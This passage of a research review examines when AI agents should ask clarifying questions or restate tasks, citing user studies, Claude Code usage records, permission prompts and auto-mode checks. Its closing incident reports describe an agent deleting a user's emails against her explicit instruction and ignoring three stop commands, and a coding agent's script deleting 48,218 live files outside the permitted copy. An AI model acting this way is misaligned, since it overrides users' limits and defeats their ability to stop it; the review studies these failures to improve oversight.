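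Better questions did not lead to better results overall. Across all of Matsnev's tests, including some with no missing details, average success fell from 28.6% to 27.0%. Even on the household tasks where half the requests were incomplete, it fell from about 41% to 37%. One DeepSeek model accounts for the drop. Its success fell from 54% to 23%, and it asked about two-thirds of complete requests, up from roughly 40%. Three of the other four models improved. Matsnev found that agents often spent so much of their reasoning on whether the request was clear that they gave little thought to the task itself.

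If that explanation is right, it supports using a separate agent, which can think about the request without using up the attention of the agent doing the work. It also supports training, which can make the judgement part of how the model normally works. Matsnev cites SAGE-Agent, a small model whose clarification accuracy rose from 36.5% to 65.2% after training.

### Could the same methods teach restating?

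None of these methods trains an agent to restate a task for the user to check, and some would discourage it. Li and colleagues count it as a failure when the model restates the query instead of asking about it, because their simulated user then has nothing to answer. Deng and colleagues use a confirmation as their example of a worthless question. Both judgements are fair in context, since the first restatement added nothing to a vague query and the second repeated what the customer had just said. But a model trained on many such cases might also stop checking its interpretation with the user before deleting something.

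A log-ratio reward could in principle give credit for a good restatement. Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the manager wants to archive the records and a 20% chance that she wants to delete them. If it asks which she wants and always gets a correct answer, the average reward is 0.8 × ln(1/0.8) + 0.2 × ln(1/0.2), or about 0.50. If it says that it will archive them, and she catches 60% of wrong restatements, the average is about 0.23. The restatement earns less because her "yes" leaves some doubt and occasionally confirms a mistake.

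Asking would therefore always earn the most reward, although restating can be the better choice when it takes the manager 12 seconds and a question takes her a minute. The reward would have to include a penalty for her time. In this example, restating earns the most if the penalty is between about 0.34 and 1.16 units of reward per minute. With a smaller penalty the agent should ask, and with a larger one it should go ahead. The right penalty also depends on how much harm a mistake would do, so it should be much lower for a deletion than for a choice of folder name.

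The simulated user would also have to miss some wrong restatements, or the agent would learn to rely on a check that real users often fail to make. It could miss more when the restatements are long or when the last twenty were correct. To set these rates realistically, researchers would first need to measure how often real users catch an agent's mistakes.

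## Experiments with users: effort, preference and misplaced trust

A few experiments with real people have measured how long they take to check an agent's work, whether they mind questions, and how many mistakes they let through. Most of the agents followed a script, so the researchers knew where the mistakes were.

### How often to check a long task

Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people use three real agents for jobs such as booking a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. On most tasks, they saw the result only at the end. If it looked wrong, they usually went back through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from that point. The researchers call this cycle confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo. Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end.

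In 5 of the 40 runs, participants failed to identify an error. The agent's account of its work could also be wrong. In one travel booking, the list of actions included a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July.

Frequent checks take up the user's time, while infrequent ones let the agent build more work on a mistake. Zhou and colleagues' model balances the two by choosing the checkpoints that minimize expected time. It gives each step a probability of success and a time for confirming, inspecting and redoing it, and assumes that one wrong step spoils all the later ones. It finds the checkpoints by working backwards from the end of the task.

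Suppose the agent has to select the old customer records and then archive them, and each step takes 10 minutes. Each check takes the manager a minute, and when she is looking for a mistake, she needs half a minute to inspect each step. She always checks the final result, so the agent only has to decide whether to stop for a check after the selection too. The table gives the expected minutes of checking and repeated work. It leaves out the first run and the time she spends explaining corrections, which are the same whether or not the agent stops.

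| Chance that each step is right | Check only at the end | Check after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9.4 | 7.8 |
| 95% | 2.8 | 3.2 |

With the less reliable agent, the extra check saves more than a minute and a half on average, because it often stops the agent from archiving the wrong records. With the more reliable one, it wastes nearly half a minute. The two schedules take equally long when each step has about a 91% chance of being right.

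For longer tasks with rare errors, the same reasoning leads to a rough rule, which is not in the paper:

steps between checks ≈ √(2c ÷ (q × (d + r)))

Here c is the time for a check, q is the chance that a step fails, and d and r are the times to inspect and redo a step. In Zhou and colleagues' simulated image-editing task, c, d and r were 10, 3 and 10 seconds. By the rule, the best spacing is then about 6 steps if one step in 25 fails and 12 if one in 100 fails, so the spacing doubles when errors become four times rarer. The full model follows a similar pattern on a 16-step task. It places checks after nearly every step if steps succeed 70% of the time or less, and only one, at the end, if they succeed 99% of the time.

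The number of checks matters more than their exact positions. When Zhou and colleagues simulated checks at random points, the task took only slightly longer at the best frequency than with their model's schedule. A company could therefore schedule checks using rough estimates of its agent's error rate.

### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. They set each step's chance of success between 87.5% and 93%, based on trial runs with real agents. At those rates, an agent would finish about a third of its 8- to 16-step tasks without a mistake.

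The model's intermediate checks cut the average task time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds when people checked only at the end to 229 seconds. Each check was also 38% quicker because there were fewer steps to review. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks. Nearly all the benefit came from catching early errors. Tasks were about 29% faster when the error came early, about 2% faster when it came in the middle, and 4.5% slower when it came late.

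These savings apply to runs that went wrong. Each participant supervised six runs with an error and one without, and the paired comparison of times uses only the six with errors. On a run without errors, extra checks can only add time. If they added 10 seconds to each such run, more than about 22% of runs would have to go wrong for the checks to save time overall. Today's agents may still fail that often on difficult tasks, but probably not on routine ones.

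The participants were also sitting at the screen throughout, so no one had to leave other work to do a check. If the manager needs four minutes to return to the task, a 10-second check takes 250 seconds of her time, and by the rule above the best spacing is five times as wide.

The model makes two other assumptions that are risky in an office. It assumes that the user notices every mistake at a checkpoint, but the air traffic recordings suggest that people who rarely hear a mistake often miss it. It also counts only time, so it treats a deletion that nobody can undo like any other step. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could include compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

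Users may misjudge how often they should check. Participants wanted fewer checks on tasks they considered simple, such as filling a shopping cart, but agents often got these tasks wrong.

### Do people mind questions?

Most people seem willing to answer a few questions if they expect a better result. Tix tested this in *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models* (2024), using a website that wrote letters, emails and short reports. Users described the document they wanted and answered three questions from the model. They then saw two drafts side by side, one based on their answers and one only on the original request.

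Across 71 documents, users preferred the draft based on their answers 41 times and the other draft 25 times, with no preference in five cases. They could then ask for changes to either draft. In the 36 cases where they did, the preference shrank to 18 against 13 and was no longer significant. Perhaps the questions mainly supplied details that users would otherwise have added when they saw a draft. If so, asking first would still save a round of corrections, but it matters less for a letter than for an action the user can't revise.

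The evidence for the first preference is also weaker than it looks. The reported p-value of 0.028 appears to come from a one-sided test, which checks for a difference only in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.06. The model was also instructed to include "creative original insights" in only one of the two drafts, so the answers may not explain the whole difference.

In the exit survey, 59% of users disagreed that the questions were annoying, and 84% said they would answer questions if this led to better results. However, users abandoned 14 of the 89 requests, and the questions may have put some of these users off.

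Users particularly liked questions that made them think. In an earlier pilot, the model had asked for things like the user's name, which users could easily have filled in later. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* reports that training changed a model's questions in a similar way. In rounds where people answered questions about a picture, the trained model asked fewer questions beginning with "Is" or "Are". For example, it asked what the scene should include, while the untrained model asked whether a statue was Roman or Greek.

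People will answer many questions, but not always correctly. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), users looking for a product answered an average of 11 to 21 questions, and 66% to 84% of them found the system helpful. Some gave up because they were tired or the questions were irrelevant. Between 12% and 17% of users' answers contradicted the description of the product they were looking for. Real users differ from most simulated ones in this way too.

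*Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023) found that low- and medium-quality questions harmed people using a search engine, and suggests that it may be better to let them search without any. A companion paper, *Asking Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Sun and colleagues), cites a large user study in which a good question improved both performance and satisfaction. An agent that asks the manager "Could you provide more details?" may therefore harm her work as well as waste her time.

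### Checking less after answering

Even good questions can lead users to miss an assistant's mistakes. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that people who had answered the assistant's questions checked its reply less carefully and accepted more errors.

The researchers recruited 180 people online and gave each of them three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or arranging a group dinner. Half the participants answered two questions before the assistant replied, and the other half got a reply immediately. Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a preference the participant hadn't yet expressed. The questions were about the preferences in two of the parts.

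One of the three replies met every requirement, and the other two each failed one. For instance, participants buying a smart lock needed it installed within a week. If they said they wanted to install it themselves, the faulty reply recommended a self-installed lock that took two weeks to arrive. The lock matched their preference but would arrive after the deadline, which was still on the screen next to the reply.

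| Measure | No questions | Two questions | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time reviewing the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds | Yes |
| Time deciding what to change | 81 seconds | 60 seconds | Yes |
| All replies accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% | Yes |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Faulty paragraphs accepted | 57% | 66% | No |
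| Faults named in a request for changes | 38% | 30% | No |
| Faults noticed, as reported afterwards | 50% | 40% | No |
| Replies for which participants opened a source | 46% | 37% | No |

The questions raised acceptance of correct replies by 15 percentage points and of faulty replies by 13. Participants became more willing to accept replies in general, but no better at telling correct ones from faulty ones.

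It is less certain that they missed more faults. They named and noticed fewer on every measure, but any of these differences could be due to chance. Participants who had answered questions also asked for fewer changes based on personal preference (11% of replies, down from 19%), presumably because they had already told the assistant what they wanted. Someone who rejected a faulty reply only because they preferred another hotel still counted as rejecting it, so part of the rise from 39% to 52% probably reflects better replies, not weaker checking. The rise from 57% to 66% for the faulty paragraphs themselves is a fairer measure of weaker checking, though it isn't statistically significant.

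The clearest sign of misplaced trust is that participants who answered questions accepted 60% of replies with a fault in a part they had been asked about, but only 43% of replies with a fault elsewhere. They also named only 23% of the faults in those parts, compared with 37% of the others. Both differences were significant. If the agent asks the manager whether to archive or delete and she chooses archive, she may see "archive" in its plan and overlook that the cutoff date is wrong.

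Grounding theory offers one explanation. When an assistant asks a question and then uses the answer, people take this as evidence that it understood them, and may consider the matter settled. Participants who had answered questions did feel better understood, rating this 5.4 out of 7 compared with 4.9, and felt less need to double-check. Their general trust in the assistant did not differ significantly, so a survey about trust might not have revealed the problem.

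The assistant also tailored the parts it had asked about to the participant's answers, but chose the other preferences at random. People may look less critically at a recommendation they like, and Zheng and colleagues can't separate this effect from that of the questions. Familiarity could also explain some of the shorter reading time, because these participants had already thought about two of the three parts while answering, and that time didn't count as review time.

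Unlike ordinary users, participants sent requests that the researchers had written, chose between prepared answers, and didn't have to live with the results. Two-thirds of the replies contained a planted fault, which is probably more than most people encounter. If people check less when faults are rarer, the experiment may understate how many faults they accept in real life. The researchers also left out factual errors, which were too hard to find. In a pilot with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement and only one spotted a factual error.

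Neither bad questions nor unusually careless users explain these results. Participants rated the questions at about 8 out of 10 for usefulness, and 143 of the 180 said they always or often compared options and checked details themselves when using AI in daily life.

### Explaining generated code

The closest software equivalent of read-back is probably a tool that writes a program and then shows the user, in readable form, what the program will do. *What It Wants Me To Say* (2023) describes a spreadsheet assistant in which the user typed a request such as "calculate average mission length" for a table of astronauts. A language model wrote the code, and a separate program translated it into numbered steps in plain English, which the user could edit and run again.

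One step divided each astronaut's hours in space by the number of times "STS" appeared in a list of missions. This counts space shuttle flights, whose names begin with STS, but misses Apollo 11. The steps exposed the mistake because they came from the code rather than the request.

The researchers compared this tool with one that gave general advice on writing requests, with 12 people in each group. Everyone in both groups completed all three tasks, so the study can't show whether plain-language steps help people catch more mistakes. The group with the steps took about 33 minutes on average, compared with 28 for the other group, but the difference wasn't significant. In interviews, people said the steps made mistakes easier to find. One had asked how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won and saw at once that the tool was counting games played there. Participants also said the steps made them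 trust the results more, which is useful only if the trust is deserved.

When the model was given the plain-language steps as a new request, the new code gave the same result only about 85% of the time. So a user could approve an accurate description and still get a different program, unless the tool runs the code it described.

### Test cases as questions

A test case can reveal a misunderstanding without describing the program. In an example from *Intent Formalization* (2026), a user asks for the elements that two lists share but doesn't say whether the result should include duplicates. The tool shows the user a test case with duplicates in the result, and if the user rejects it, the tool discards every program that keeps them.

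The tool, TiCoder, comes from *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024). It has a language model write several possible programs and tests, runs the programs on the tests, and shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly, so that either answer eliminates about half of them. Tests on which all the programs behave identically come last, because the user's answer can't help to choose between the programs.

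Fakhoury and colleagues tried this with 15 programmers, each of whom used three versions of the assistant on different tasks. The programmers had to identify the correct program among the assistant's suggestions, or recognise that none was correct.

| Version | Correct judgements | Average time | Reported mental effort (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five programs, no tests | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
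| User approves or rejects two tests | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| User supplies the result of two tests | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

Approving or rejecting tests significantly improved participants' judgements, while supplying the results did not. Both kinds of test reduced mental effort, but the differences in time weren't significant. The improvement in judgements is the best evidence in these experiments that a form of read-back helps people catch mistakes in software. However, the tests also removed some of the wrong programs, leaving three or four to review instead of five, which may explain part of the improvement. The sample was also small, with 15 participants. *Intent Formalization* describes them as professional developers, but the original paper lists nine as academics.

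A user's approval of a right answer doesn't show that they would have rejected a wrong one. In one of the tests, the task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from zero. When the tool proposed 0 as the answer for 1, 2, 4 and 6, everyone correctly approved. When people had to supply the answer themselves, half of them said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that if the tool had proposed 3, some users might not have caught the mistake.

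A wrong answer from the user eliminates every correct program. In a larger test, the researchers simulated a user who was always right. With one answer, GPT-4's success rate on a set of short programming problems rose from 67% to 82%, and four more answers raised it only to 84%. Real users would gain less, but most of the benefit would probably still come from the first good question.

Later work gives reasons to doubt that people can check more abstract descriptions. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) gave programmers a written description of a function and generated statements about how it should behave, and found that they judged the statements poorly and with too much confidence. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) studied whether business users could find flaws from plain-language explanations, and suggests that other forms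 of explanation may support more reliable judgements. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people supervising an agent's plans, warns that participants may have overlooked wrong but convincing steps.

Concrete examples may be easier to judge than general statements, though none of these studies compared the two directly. If they are, the agent should show the manager its rule along with three customers it is about to archive and one borderline case it will leave alone. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) proposes another way to reduce the work, by writing a readable account of the program and highlighting the suspicious parts for the user to check.

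### When a better answer gets a weaker check

Questions can improve the agent's work but also make the user less likely to notice the remaining mistakes. Whether the user benefits depends on how many mistakes the questions prevent. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study accepted 39% of faulty replies without questions and 52% with them. At face value, these figures mean that questions would have to reduce the number of faulty replies by a quarter just to keep the number of accepted faults the same.

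When an essential fact is missing, asking about it can easily prevent serious mistakes. In Pu and colleagues' tests on shortened instructions, asking questions reduced the number of tasks Claude Opus 4.5 failed from 53 in 100 to 22. A question about a minor preference might prevent hardly any serious mistakes and still make the user feel that the agent has everything under control. The earlier estimates of a user's time leave out this drawback of over-asking.

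It also makes a restatement after a question less useful. The earlier worked example assumed that one question in ten failed and that the manager would still catch 60% of mistakes. Adding a restatement was then worthwhile if a mistake would waste more than about 17 minutes. Zheng and colleagues' participants rejected 43% of faulty paragraphs when they had answered no questions, but only 28% when a question had covered the matter. If the manager's rate fell in the same proportion, to 39%, a mistake would have to waste about 26 minutes to justify the restatement.

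A restatement might work better if it didn't begin by repeating the user's request. If the agent says "I'll archive the records, as you asked", the manager may simply approve, but "This will include 40 customers who bought something last year" gives her a specific detail to disagree with. Zheng and colleagues suggest asking users to compare the result with specific requirements instead of asking them to confirm again in general terms, though they haven't tested this.

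They also suggest that the assistant take extra care with the parts it has asked about, because users are least likely to find mistakes there. In their experiment, the broken requirements were all in the original request. An agent can check its plan against every limit in the manager's message before showing it to her, which takes none of her time.

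## Usage records: how often deployed agents stop and how people respond

The participants in these experiments knew researchers were studying them, and few had anything to lose from a wrong result. Usage records show what people do when an agent is working on something they need. Anthropic has published several sets of figures for Claude Code, its programming agent.

### When Claude Code stops to ask

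Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) divides each session into turns, which start when the agent begins work and end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The researchers had Claude rate the complexity of the user's goal in 500,000 sessions, then compared how often the agent asked for clarification with how often users interrupted it.

Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it asked in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%, according to Anthropic chart values given in *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Cosmic. Anthropic takes the increase as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. That may be right, but complex tasks also involve longer turns, which give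 an agent more chances to stop. Even an agent that asked at random after one step in a hundred would ask in more of its turns on complex tasks.

The reasons for stopping are more informative than the totals.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
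| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only the 13% is clarification in the strict sense. An agent that asks for a password or a test result may have fully understood the instruction. Some of the choices between approaches probably belong with the 13%, since "archive or delete?" is such a choice, but others must be technical decisions the user had never thought about. The requests for approval are the closest to read-back.

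The comparison with interruptions is less favorable to Claude when it covers only vague requests and missing context or corrections. If the reasons had the same shares on the most complex tasks as overall, Claude asked about a vague request in about 2.1% of turns on those tasks (13% of 16.4%), and users interrupted with missing context or corrections in about 2.3% (32% of 7.1%). This is a rough estimate, and some of the corrections were surely about plain mistakes, but it suggests that users volunteered missing information about as often as Claude asked about vague wording.

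Nobody tested whether Claude's questions were necessary, or counted the times it should have asked and didn't. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments. Claude also assigned the labels, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking them against the sessions by hand. The figures cover one company's product, used overwhelmingly for software, in late 2025 and early 2026.

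The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so most users were probably still at the screen when Claude stopped, and a question would hardly have interrupted them. The manager who goes off to do something else is more like the users with the longest turns. At the 99.9th percentile, turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

### How users change with experience

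Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session, which would raise the rate of automatic approval among those who remained, even if no one changed their habits. An interruption shows that the user was watching, but not how many mistakes they missed.

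*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, found that users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Claude made the remaining 30% or so of the planning decisions. Users may have been glad to leave many of these to the agent, but the manager would want to hear about this kind of decision if "clean up" turned out to mean "delete".

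Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, with about twelve for users whom Claude rated as experts in the task and about five for novices. An agent can therefore take more actions on a misunderstanding before an expert notices it. Experts probably cause fewer misunderstandings, though, because Claude identified them partly by their precise instructions.

### Actions that users can't undo

For its February study, Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command) from the public interface other companies use to access its models. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that asked for confirmation only before those calls would stop about once every 125 calls, which most users could probably tolerate.

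The share of tasks with an irreversible action must be higher than the 0.8% rate for individual actions. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns of ten actions each. If each action had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 27% of these sessions would include at least one. The real figure is probably lower because irreversible actions tend to cluster in certain jobs. Claude Code may also differ from the agents in the sample. Claude had to judge each call from limited context, which may not show whether the company has a backup that would make a deletion reversible.

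People appeared to be involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, so supervision was less common where a misunderstanding could affect more steps. Both figures are upper limits because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

### Approving without reading

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked the user's permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 93% of prompts, according to an early Anthropic figure cited by the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. By August they approved 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

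A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 99% of the commands were safe and useful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. To find out whether users were reading the prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one permission prompt in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

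At that rate, a user's approval is weak evidence that a command is safe. Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous, and users approve all the safe ones and refuse 13.6% of the dangerous ones. Approval then lowers the chance that a command is dangerous only from 1% to about 0.87%. In the earlier worked example, restating a task was never the best choice if the manager caught fewer than 20% of wrong restatements. She might catch more than the testers did, because a sentence about customer records is easier for her to judge than a shell command.

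The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. Those who had already clicked through 50 prompts may also have been hastier to begin with, which could explain part of the decline. Anthropic published the experiment to support a change to its product. Still, people would have to be several times more careful with their own work for these prompts to be a dependable check.

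Users also avoid prompts altogether. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Asking too often wastes time and can also lead users to turn off every prompt, including the few that matter.

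### Alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have the same problem with prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies, interactions and unsuitable doses. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a review of earlier studies, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. Overriding an alert is much like approving a permission prompt, since in both cases the person tells the computer to go ahead.

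However, an override can be correct. Nanji and colleagues examined 157,483 alerts at US outpatient practices in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014). Prescribers overrode 52.6% of them. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged 53% appropriate on average, but the share varied widely by type of alert. Prescribers overrode allergy alerts and kidney-function alerts at similar rates (about 77% and 78%), yet the researchers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney ones.

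So a high override rate alone doesn't show that an alert is useless. A hospital that removed every alert with a rate above 75% would be right to drop the allergy alerts but badly wrong to drop the kidney ones. A company that wants its agent to ask for fewer confirmations has to check a sample of approvals to see how many the user should have refused. The hospital figures and the 97% show that people go ahead despite a large share of the warnings they get, including some they should heed, but they don't show how many confirmations are too many.

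### Automatic checks and plans

Anthropic responded by removing most of the prompts. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans start in auto mode, in which a second program checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. After a block, Claude looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for permission.

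Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. People had approved 800 of the commands it blocked and stopped only six that it allowed, so adding human review would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point. Cursor, a rival coding tool, has a similar checker that blocks about 4% of the actions it examines. Only about 7% of chats that use the checker are interrupted, because the agent can often find another way to proceed.

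This kind of check recognises dangerous commands well but, like a second model checking a restatement, it may miss a misunderstanding because its only evidence of what the manager wanted is a vague request. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Claude Code can describe what it intends to do and wait for approval. Users rejected 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests to run a single command. A plan is a read-back of the agent's interpretation, so this difference is the best sign in the usage records that people engage with read-back when it covers something they care about. Some users must have rejected plans even though the agent had understood them, because they changed their minds on seeing the plan or wanted a different technical approach. People who ask for a plan also probably intend to revise it.

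Other products also check before they start. When it launched in 2024, Google's Deep Research showed users a research plan they could edit, and OpenAI's tool of the same name, launched in 2025, usually asked a few questions first. Both then worked for several minutes or more without the user. Checking at the start avoids the most wasted work, but the work may reveal unforeseen problems, so the agent may need to ask again later.

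### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should decide whether to ask. OpenAI introduced its current version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* on 29 October 2026. It wants its models to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to what people intend. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what someone wants, and OpenAI has expanded its guidance on controlling and communicating side effects.

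*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that OpenAI wants its model to cover all the likely meanings of an ambiguous request where it can. The model should check with the user when it expects that they might not endorse the request on reflection, and seek clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed. OpenAI also tells the model not to treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Under this rule, an agent that is 80% sure the manager would choose to delete the customer records still doesn't have her permission to delete them.

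The rule on side effects, however, has become weaker. It used to be at the "root" level, where nobody could override it, and is now at the "user" level, so a user can explicitly set it aside. Mowshowitz regrets this but says it may make little practical difference. In the version OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier, the advice to state assumptions and ask questions was only a guideline, the weakest level, which context can override without the user saying anything.

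In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model to look for the most plausible reading of a request and to ask when the request is genuinely ambiguous. Because waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long autonomous tasks, Anthropic suggests that Claude find a way to ask its question and keep working in the meantime, or make choices that are clear and easy to reverse. But it advises special caution about destructive actions, and says a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before one.

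This is close to what the theory recommends, since it weighs the time lost against the harm a mistake would do. But both companies leave that judgment to the model, and the benchmarks suggest that models make it unevenly. For example, successive GPT-5 models became worse at holding back in Liu and colleagues' test. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

### Codes, dates and amounts in voice agents

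Voice agents, which handle tasks such as rebooking a flight by telephone, have more reason than other agents to repeat a user's exact words because they may mishear the user. An agent that hears each character correctly 99% of the time will get about 6% of six-character codes wrong.

Speech recognition is usually measured by the share of words that the software gets wrong, which hides this problem. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) points out that a transcript with one wrong character in a confirmation code scores almost perfectly, even though the code is useless. Its test of voice agents therefore checks codes, names and dates separately. It also counts skipping a required confirmation as a failure of accuracy, even if the agent completes the task.

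Designers of telephone systems distinguish two ways of confirming what a caller said. In explicit confirmation, which is a read-back, the system asks "Did you say the fourteenth of May?" and waits for an answer. In implicit confirmation, which is a spoken version of a stated assumption, the system includes the date in its next question, as in "What time would you like to leave on the fourteenth of May?", and the caller can object or just answer. Implicit confirmation is quicker, but a caller who is thinking about the time may not notice that the date is wrong, so it suits details that are easy to change later.

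A voice agent may also record the right code but mispronounce it, leading the caller to "correct" an entry that had no mistake. For this reason, Bogavelli and colleagues score the audio itself, with particular attention to codes, dates and amounts of money.

A voice agent shouldn't repeat everything, because a caller can't skim or reread a long reply. EVA-Bench scores agents on brevity and timing as well as accuracy, and none of the 12 systems tested passed on both accuracy and the caller's experience in more than half of its conversations. The callers were simulated, and the test doesn't measure how many errors a read-back would have caught. For a flight change, an agent should probably read back the booking code, the new date and the fee, and leave out details the caller can check in the confirmation email.

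## Incident reports: what asking or restating would have prevented

Usage records show how agents and users behave on average, but seldom how a particular disaster happened. Incident reports show this, and they often include the user's instruction. In three incidents from 2026, an agent deleted files or emails that its user wanted to keep. Asking a question or restating the task at the start would probably have prevented at most one of these losses.

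### A rule lost in a large inbox

In February, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, let an open-source agent called OpenClaw work on her email. In a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), she says she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting anyway. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times. The agent carried on, writing notes such as "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

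The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, reports the loss of hundreds of emails. Some of the loss may have been temporary, since the agent's notes refer to moving mail to the trash, and Gmail normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days.

Yue blames compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the agent's software replaces the earlier part with a summary. The same request had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and she says the agent lost her instruction in the process.

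Yue's explanation is plausible, given how often agents lose limits and exceptions over long tasks, but it isn't certain. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and thought she might have missed one. When she asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it said yes and admitted breaking the rule, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). That reply is poor evidence against her explanation, because her question reminded the agent of the rule, and language models tend to agree with what a question implies.

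A clarifying question at the start would not have helped, since Yue had already answered the obvious one. An initial restatement would have been correct, but compaction could then have removed it along with the instruction. Repeating the rule every few steps might have helped, because a recent copy is more likely to survive. The agent could also keep standing limits in a file that its software reloads after each compaction. 3DTested's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director* reports that OpenClaw had such a file and edited it after the incident. But an agent can still ignore a rule it has just read, so a better safeguard is software that blocks every deletion until the user approves it.

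The incident also shows the risk of relying on stated assumptions. The agent displayed its commands as it ran them. Yue did the hear-back properly, objecting within about a minute, but the agent didn't wait for her reply or act on it.

### A test copy that led to the originals

In September, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reported the story from the post, which is no longer online. Cross (2026) gives the developer's instruction as "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original" in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, and warns that nobody has independently verified the account.

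Claude was repairing software for analysing stock-options data, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. Most of the work went well, but Claude also had to rebuild a test environment containing junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to folders elsewhere. A cleanup script followed them out of the test copy and deleted the working files. Claude had written the script, according to the French report *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*. The deletion also wrecked the project's local Git repository, which held earlier versions of its files. Reddit users criticised the developer for having no remote backup.

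If the reported wording is right, the instruction was clear. If Claude had said that it would delete the test copy, rebuild it and leave the originals alone, the developer would have approved, because that was what they wanted. The mistake was in what the script did, as with the pilot who read back the right radio frequency and then dialled the wrong one.

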